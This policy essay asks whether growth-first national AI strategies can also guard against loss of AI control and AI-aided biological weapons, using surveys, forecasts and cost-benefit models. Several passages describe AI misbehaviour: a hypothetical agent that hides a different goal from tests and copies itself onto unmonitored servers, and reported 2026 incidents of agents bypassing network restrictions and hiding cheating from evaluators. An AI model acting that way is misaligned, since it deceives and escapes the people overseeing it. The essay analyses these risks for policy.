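# Can development-first national AI strategies accommodate low-probability catastrophic risks?

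## What development-first AI strategies are and which catastrophes are at issue

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from artificial intelligence and what it will fund, build and regulate to get it. Dozens of governments have published one, and most put the economy first. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), which compared such documents, found that 95% listed economic competitiveness as an objective and 90% listed scientific leadership. Poorer countries also want to catch up with richer ones. According to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), African strategies present AI first as a development opportunity and generally treat risk as secondary. Nigeria, for instance, ties AI to its goal of becoming a trillion-dollar economy.

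A development-first strategy is a national AI plan whose main aim is growth or modernization, with risk control subordinate to that aim. Such a plan can still include long chapters on privacy, ethics and security. The doubt is about dangers that look unlikely and have never happened but would be enormous if they did. The two that matter most here are people losing control of AI systems and people using AI to make biological weapons. Whether a government with such a plan can also guard against these dangers depends a good deal on what "subordinate" means in the plan.

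### Three ways to put growth first

The plainest development-first strategy rejects any precaution that would reduce growth. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, came close to this in the Statement on AI for Prosperity they issued at their 2025 summit. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the word "safety" never appears in it. The leaders' main worries in the statement were strain on power grids and the chance that some people would miss out on the technology.

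A government can also pursue growth as hard as it likes up to a hard constraint, a fixed safety limit that nobody may exceed whatever the economic benefit. A haulage firm works this way when it schedules as many deliveries as possible but never sends a truck over a bridge that cannot bear its weight. For AI, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) outlines something similar. It describes AI as a welcome driver of industrial transformation, but where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and a way to shut the system down. Governments would still have to choose the thresholds. A plan like this is a borderline case of development-first, because growth guides decisions only within the limit.

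Other governments value safety because it helps adoption. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which over 100 experts contributed, that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption" and lead to prosperity. This is a good reason for safety work, since people avoid products they distrust, but it applies only to harms people notice, such as a wave of voice-cloning scams, which lowers trust within weeks. A catastrophe that has not happened does not lower trust, so a ministry that follows this reasoning will fund reliable chatbots and fraud detection, and may find that public warnings about rare disasters work against its own adoption targets.

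Real governments mix these approaches, sometimes within one document, so the label on a plan settles little.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Experts disagree about how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the competing definitions and instead proposed a scale of severity and persistence. "Deviations", the lowest level, do some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction. The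 bounded and strict kinds are the catastrophes a national plan would need to guard against.

In one pathway, a company trains an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision, using a reward that only roughly matches what the company wants. The agent learns a slightly different goal, and testing misses this because the agent behaves differently when it detects a test. The company then gives it access to cloud servers and permission to run code, and the agent pursues its goal by copying itself onto machines that nobody is monitoring. By the time the operators notice, stopping it would mean switching off data centres or networks that hospitals and banks depend on. This pathway requires a capable system, a harmful propensity and an environment that gives the system an opportunity to act on it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these same conditions.

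That report, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet pose such a risk. Events in 2026 cast some doubt on that judgement. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions, tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, described these events in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that all three conditions had occurred together in a real system. People stopped the activity, which probably makes it a deviation on the Apollo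 scale. The panel gave no probability for a severe case, and it warned that stopping this one did not guarantee that people could stop more capable agents.

Loss of control can occur without an AI system having a hidden goal. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes adversarial cases, in which a system works against its overseers, from accidental ones. In an accidental case, many AI systems might compete for energy, or for cash in financial markets, faster than any human can follow, until they exhaust the supply.

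### Biological misuse

Biological misuse is the use of AI by people who intend harm to design, make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The pathway starts with someone who lacks the necessary training. At that person's request, an AI system gathers scattered technical information, explains it at their level and helps work out why a laboratory procedure failed, which once required an experienced colleague. If the resulting agent spreads from person to person, the harm no longer depends on what the attacker does next.

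How much AI adds in practice remains uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It also notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. But trials comparing people with and without AI assistance gave mixed results, and some experts hold that the need for equipment, regulated materials and hands-on skill still stops most novices.

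### How these differ from everyday AI harms

Fraud, deepfakes and biased decisions are already common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents and hazards reported in the news. According to the World Internet Conference, the OECD's monitor had about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. Some of the rise may reflect heavier media coverage.

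Everyday harms such as fraud and biased decisions happen often, so a government can manage them by trial and error. It tightens a rule, tracks the number of cases and adjusts. Much of the damage can also be repaired, as when a bank refunds a defrauded customer or a court overturns a biased decision. Trial and error fails for an event that may happen only once and that nobody can undo. Fraud may well deserve more attention this year, but a government can become very good at handling everyday harms without learning much about rare ones.

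### Expected loss, and why growth planning misses it

A tail risk is an outcome that looks unlikely but is so harmful that it can dominate the expected loss. The name comes from the thin far end, or tail, of a probability curve. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a country faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe worth 50 years of its output:

1/1,000 × 50 years of output = 0.05 years of output, or 5% of one year's output.

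The inputs are invented, and estimates of the real probabilities differ enormously, but the calculation shows how a remote event can outweigh a familiar one. If AI-enabled fraud were certain to cost the same country 1% of output every year, the fraud would get heavy news coverage, but the expected loss from the catastrophe would be five times as large. By this calculation, a measure that halved the catastrophic risk would be worth up to 2.5% of output a year.

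A finance ministry with a five-year plan may pass over the measure even if it costs only 1% of output, which would be a bargain. The measure would raise the chance of getting through the five years without a catastrophe from about 99.5% to about 99.75%. No statistic will ever show that difference, but the cost and any growth given up will appear in the accounts every year. Even competent, honest officials have little reason to buy something that will almost certainly look like waste if their careers depend on measured output.

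Most of the harm would also fall on people in other countries or future generations. A pandemic or a runaway AI system can cross borders, and extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Suppose only a tenth of the 50 years' loss falls on the country's present citizens. A government that counts only them leaves out most of the victims. It would correctly calculate an expected loss of 0.5% of output, a tenth of the full figure, and rank fraud first among its risks.

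Governments also lack information about these risks. A planning ministry can look up its country's growth rate, but it has no comparable figure for them. In its July Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The panel added in a later brief that no single country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

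### The case for growth first

Defenders of growth have a serious reply, which is that poverty is certain to kill people. Suppose faster growth in a country of 100 million people would prevent 20,000 deaths a year through clean water, clinics and better food, and the country also faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million of its people. The expected toll of the catastrophe is 10,000 deaths a year, so a precaution that removed the whole risk but prevented all of that extra growth would, on average, kill twice as many people as it saved. AI can add to the benefits of growth, since front-line health workers in poor areas already use it to give better care, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes.

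These numbers are invented too, and the conclusion depends on them. If the catastrophe would kill all 100 million people, the expected toll rises to 100,000 a year and the precaution is clearly worth taking. It is also worth taking if it gives up only a twentieth of the extra growth rather than all of it. The answer therefore depends partly on how bad the worst case is and partly on how much growth safety measures give up, and the second question gets far less attention than it should. An argument against halting AI, for example, doesn't carry over to screening orders for dangerous DNA, which would slow growth much less.

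Defenders also say that growth pays for safety. Rich countries can afford sound buildings, flood defences and disease surveillance, and poor countries that grow will be able to afford them later. This works well for dangers from outside the economy, such as earthquakes, but less well when the growing industry creates the danger, which may then arrive before the country can afford protection. For AI, the argument seems stronger on biological misuse than on loss of control. Hospitals and laboratories limit the damage from any outbreak, but it is much less clear how general wealth would help with loss of control.

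A country that imports its AI could give up the benefits and hardly change the global risk. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to estimates in the same Preliminary Report. For most governments, this is a strong reason not to slow AI adoption generally. It does not apply to the United States or China, and even an importer decides what its own laboratories may do and whether an AI agent may run its power grid.

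Finally, early rules can be badly designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. This dilemma is a reason to avoid detailed regulation based on guesses, but a much weaker reason to avoid deciding in advance what evidence would be enough to act on.

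Together, these arguments are a case against costly, sweeping precautions, but not against a few limits that would rarely constrain development. A growth-minded government could accept such limits without giving up its aim.

### Five tests

It is hard to tell from a government's general language about safety whether it has accepted such limits. Five tests make the question more specific, and they apply to AI plans as well as to older industries such as nuclear power.

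1. The policy names the catastrophe. "Trustworthy AI" may mean nothing more than fair hiring software. Stix and colleagues warn that without a workable definition of loss of control, officials may miss early signs of it or raise false alarms.
2. The policy gives the catastrophe an owner, a body that must answer for it. When six ministries share a risk, each can suppose that another is watching.
3. The policy sets a trigger, a stated finding or event that obliges an authority to act. Without one, officials can always wait for better evidence, and growth is a standing reason to wait.
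4. The policy lets the owner stop activity at a cost to growth. This is what separates a hard constraint from advice. Legal power may not be enough, since Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will more readily order a shutdown if they know the country can live through it, which makes food supplies and backup power part of the matter.
5. The policy pays for the work. Testing and inspection need staff and equipment in the quiet years too, when a finance ministry sees nothing for its money.

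A policy may pass some of these tests and fail others. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries' readiness for frontier AI risks in general and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for restricting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment, or for reporting incidents and near misses. This suggests that governments find it easier to assign an owner than to set triggers or grant powers to stop. The tests also differ in importance. An agency with a clear mandate and a good budget but no power to halt anything can warn a government about a catastrophe, but ministers who are also responsible for growth decide whether to act.

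## How likely experts think the catastrophes are

Whether a government should give anyone the power to halt an AI project depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. A development-first strategy is easiest to defend if a catastrophe is very unlikely. In the best-known survey, however, the typical AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at about 1 in 20. Forecasters with strong track records have given much lower figures, and some safety researchers at the leading companies give much higher ones.

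### Surveys of AI researchers

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The respondents saw about a one in three chance that superintelligent AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, though "bad" could include many outcomes less severe than extinction.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers more precise questions. One was about the chance that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large figures.

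Small changes in the question's wording affected the answers. When the question covered only the next 100 years, the median stayed at 5% and the mean was 14.4%, a figure *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also cites. When it asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be likelier than all the ways combined. The inconsistency may arise because different people answered each version, but it is probably because naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

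*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 37.8% seems to come from a question in which, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), respondents had to assume that AI could already outperform humans at every task. Anyone who doubts that such AI will arrive would give a lower probability without that assumption.

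The choice of respondents matters even more than the wording. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction asked their audience a lightly adapted version of the 5% question, the mean answer was 50.5%. The answer was probably so high mainly because people who go to such an event are already worried about the risk, though AI had also advanced a good deal in the two years since the researchers' survey.

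Newer surveys are of limited help. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A person could hold that policy preference whether they put the risk at 2% or 40%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers, and almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Models learn from human writing, including these surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence.

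### Forecasters with track records

Another approach is to ask people with good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Participants had months to debate one another, but the two medians still differed about eightfold.

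Both groups thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. But the tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, so its forecasts are better evidence of how much thoughtful people disagree than of the current risk.

### Loss of control: low now, disputed later

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in detail that the risk from the models of mid-2026 is low. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that tests would probably have exposed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from narrower kinds. Anthropic admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the argument. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out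 that the company had also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also given limited capabilities as part of the reason for a low rating.

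If the risk is low because models are weak, it stays low only while they stay weak. That should worry a government that puts growth first, because stronger models are the aim of AI companies and often of the growth plan itself. The change may also come quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring loss-of-control risk and that it is hard to put a confident limit on it even for the next few months.

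The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had also judged that current systems were not capable of causing a severe loss of control. The 2025 edition reached the same conclusion about the systems of its day. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites that edition in stating that experts have no consensus on how likely such scenarios are.

Estimates for the years ahead are higher and vary far more. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects other figures from around the same time. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no stated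 time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates don't contradict METR, which was judging models that already existed.

Other insiders describe the risk without numbers. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it.

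Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is at the other extreme. Grey and Segerie list his estimate as below 0.01%. LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe by fixing faults as they appear, as they did with jet engines. The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against his first claim, since agents evaded restrictions that their developers had set. They fit the second better, since people did stop the agents. But the pessimists doubt that someone will still be able to fix the problem after every fault.

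### Biological misuse

Forecasts of biosecurity risks are more useful because the question is narrower and part of it can be tested in a laboratory. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

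Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. Tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, showed that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. By the experts' reasoning, the yearly risk should then have been closer to 1.5% than 0.3%.

But a different panel of 77 forecasters, whom the institute first surveyed some months later, again gave a median of 0.3%, although the question had changed slightly and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Perhaps these forecasters thought the troubleshooting test was a poor guide to real danger, or perhaps people settle on a figure like 0.3% largely regardless of the evidence.

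The panel's main task was to predict the results of a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks and the materials for several laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025, a few of them without their usual biosecurity safeguards. All three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with AI. The median forecaster had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, perhaps because experts forget how hard the basics are.

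After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who returned lowered their estimated probability of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. That modest change seems about right. If the groups were of equal size, the percentages amount to about five successes in one group and four in the other, and a trial with so few successes could easily miss a moderate effect.

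Newer models may help more. The forecasters said that if a later trial found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of a major outbreak would rise to 0.7%. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. This is a reason to distrust the reassuring result from 2025, but it can't replace that result because Amodei gave no figures in the reply.

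*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the damage with a simple model in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on a few very large outbreaks.

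Safeguards lower these forecasts a great deal. In the institute's earlier study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With protections against tricking the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the figure fell to 0.4%. The lower figure assumes the protections work, but Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of the classifiers it uses to catch dangerous requests had a gap for eleven months.

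### What the numbers can support

Nobody can calculate the risk of a severe loss of control over AI from past frequency, the way an airline regulator can divide crashes by flights, because no such event has happened. A few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the true risk were 20% a year, there would be about an even chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

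Good forecasters are well calibrated, which means that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. But their record comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and they may not be as well calibrated on a unique event decades away. Even the short-run record on AI is mixed. Forecasters expected AI to match top virologists years later than it did, and then expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Because these errors point in opposite directions, a planner cannot correct for them by raising every forecast.

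Personal estimates also come from a skewed sample, because people who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to work on AI safety, and those who think the idea absurd rarely bother to calculate a figure. Reports garble the figures too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, while other lists have 10–20%. Shendruk objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is a fair criticism of their precision, but it applies equally to LeCun's 0.01%, and a lack of data is no reason to assume that the risk is zero.

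Comparisons within one group of experts are more reliable than the absolute probabilities the group gives. If the same experts estimate that safeguards would cut a risk by two-thirds, their shared biases partly cancel out, and the estimate is directly relevant to deciding whether to adopt the safeguards.

### A range that a planner could defend

The estimates cover different periods, so the table shows each as an average chance per year. This is a simplification, since the risk probably changes as AI improves.

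| Estimate | Event | Period | Chance | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Median forecaster in Parry and colleagues, after the trial | Major human-caused outbreak | 2028 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
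| Median expert for the Forecasting Research Institute, if AI matches top virologists | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A planner could defend putting the chance of an extinction-level loss of control at roughly 0.4% to 10% over the century, or 0.005% to 0.1% a year. The low figure comes from superforecasters and the high figure from the survey question about control. Neither group was chosen for its views on AI risk. Both groups answered before the incidents of 2026, which is a reason to lean towards the high figure. Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year is a sensible stress test. A bounded loss of control is presumably more likely, but none of these studies includes a separate estimate of it.

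A defensible estimate for the chance of a major human-caused epidemic is 0.2% to 1.5% a year. That includes laboratory accidents and attacks that don't involve AI, so AI's contribution could be from almost nothing to a little over one percentage point. The total risk is hard to call low over a ten-year plan, when it comes to between 2% and 14%.

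## What standard cost-benefit analysis says about spending to prevent catastrophe

Finance ministries already have cost-benefit analysis for deciding how much to spend on safety. It converts the effects of a measure into money and favours the measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Governments use it for road barriers and air pollution limits, and could use it for the risks from engineered pandemics or AI. It suits a development-first government because it requires no special concern for safety or for future generations. The results depend heavily on how much a given sum can reduce the risk and on whose lives the government counts.

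### Putting a price on a small risk

Analysts first put a monetary value on lowering the chance of death, using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is the total amount a population would pay for small reductions in individual risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million and, on average, one fewer of them would die, so their VSL is $10 million, though this is not a price on any particular person's life.

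Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or by observing their behavior, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

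Turning the definition around gives the amount a person would pay for a safety measure:

payment per person = risk removed × VSL

Dividing both sides by GDP per head gives the payment as a share of yearly GDP:

share of yearly GDP = risk removed × (VSL ÷ GDP per head)

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), applies this method to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, removing the whole risk is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each American, or roughly 118% of annual GDP per head (about $85,000). This is more reasonable than its size suggests, because it protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life and people could pay it over 10 to 20 years, at very roughly 5–10% of income a year.

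The $100,000 is the value of removing the entire risk, so a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth only $10,000 per person. The figure also extrapolates beyond the evidence, since VSL studies usually deal with risks of around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size may not have $100,000 to spend on avoiding a larger one.

### Jones's full model

Jones deals with the second problem by assuming that each further dollar a person gives up hurts more than the last. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. Extinction then either happens or does not, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The person chooses safety spending x to maximise

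u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here y is income, u is the satisfaction that consumption brings, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the remaining life and β discounts that value for the wait. The best choice is the point at which one more dollar of safety costs as much in lost enjoyment as it adds in expected future life. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors:

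s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here, s is the share of income spent on safety, and v is the value of remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a 1% risk and a cautious guess of 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so Jones suggests that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

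The full estimate requires an assumption about how spending lowers risk. In Jones's baseline, money can remove only half of the 1% risk, however much people spend. Spending equal to one year's GDP removes half of that removable part, a second year's worth removes half of what is left, and so on. The model's optimum is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

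| Change from the baseline | Jones's optimal spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The VSL is $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

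Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. Spending nothing was optimal in a third of them, typically because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages are probably much too high, because they conflict with the value of a statistical life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and remove a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. This seems to happen because the March 2025 version of the model weighs the value of a remaining life against one year of sacrifice, although the sacrifice lasts ten. If all ten years count, the baseline optimum falls to zero. Spending a whole year's GDP, or $85,000 per person,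 would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, worth $25,000, and even the first dollar buys well under a dollar's worth of safety. The other scenarios and the simulations have the same problem. Jones's quick estimate still supports some spending, but spreading it over ten years reduces it from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $50 billion for the United States.

The 1% risk is also at the top of the range a planner could defend for an extinction-level loss of control, which is 0.05% to 1% over ten years. Jones accepts that at a risk of 0.1%, optimal spending would be zero even in the original calculation.

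But the baseline is a poor guide to what the first few billion dollars could achieve. Nobody knows how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk, and no government is considering spending that much. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put question marks beside the effectiveness figure of 0.01. He praised Jones for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data. A better test starts with specific measures and what they cost.

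### Comparisons with Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones supports the case for large spending by comparing AI with Covid-19. The pandemic posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response. If many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones and two colleagues had earlier estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

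The comparison shows that a rich society can bear a large cost to save lives, but not that 4% was the right amount, as Jones admits. Lashkari points out that Covid was clearly linked to individual deaths and that the costs of responding to it were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would involve. Staying at home in 2020 also mainly protected a person's own household, whereas protection from extinction is shared with everyone on Earth.

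In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Judith Chevalier proposes asteroids as a closer parallel. Chevalier roughly calculates that the United States spent $3 billion on planetary defence, a generous estimate, and cut the chance of a fatal strike over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that reduction prevents about 4,000 expected deaths at roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would suggest.

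One explanation for the low spending, which Chevalier raises, is that the public cannot easily judge whether spending on a very small risk is adequate. Another is that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case multiplying the VSL by the population overstates the loss. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because in a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. Many people would instead say that the VSL understates the loss from extinction, because it leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

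### Measures that governments could buy now

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the United States to reduce the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI killing at least 5 billion people. The package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they judge that it would lower the chance of such a disaster during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

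With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a disaster of this size would kill at least five-ninths of them. The package therefore lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 points, and the benefit follows in three steps:

- 0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 expected deaths prevented
- 181,500 × $7 million, the lowest official VSL = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

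The last step discounts the benefit at 7% a year, as if the government paid the whole cost at once and gained nothing for ten years. The package still passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the life-years it would save belong to Americans already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

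The weak part of the argument is the estimate that the package would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. The estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it leaves some room for error because, on their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points.

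Most of the money in the package goes to biological measures, many of which can be justified without forecasting anything unprecedented. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. Judging by history, a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, so this would remove a fifth of the existing risk. A ministry focused on growth could accept this argument even if it rejected every estimate of extinction risk.

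AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. On the same cautious assumptions, spending that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. If the risk of an extinction-level loss of control over ten years is only 0.05%, the bottom of the defensible range, the programme would have to remove about 3% of that risk to break even. If the risk is 1%, it would have to remove less than 0.2% of it. Nobody has shown that $10 billion would achieve either reduction, but both are modest targets, and the case for spending a few billion dollars holds across a wide range of opinions about the danger. The same reasoning does not support spending trillions.

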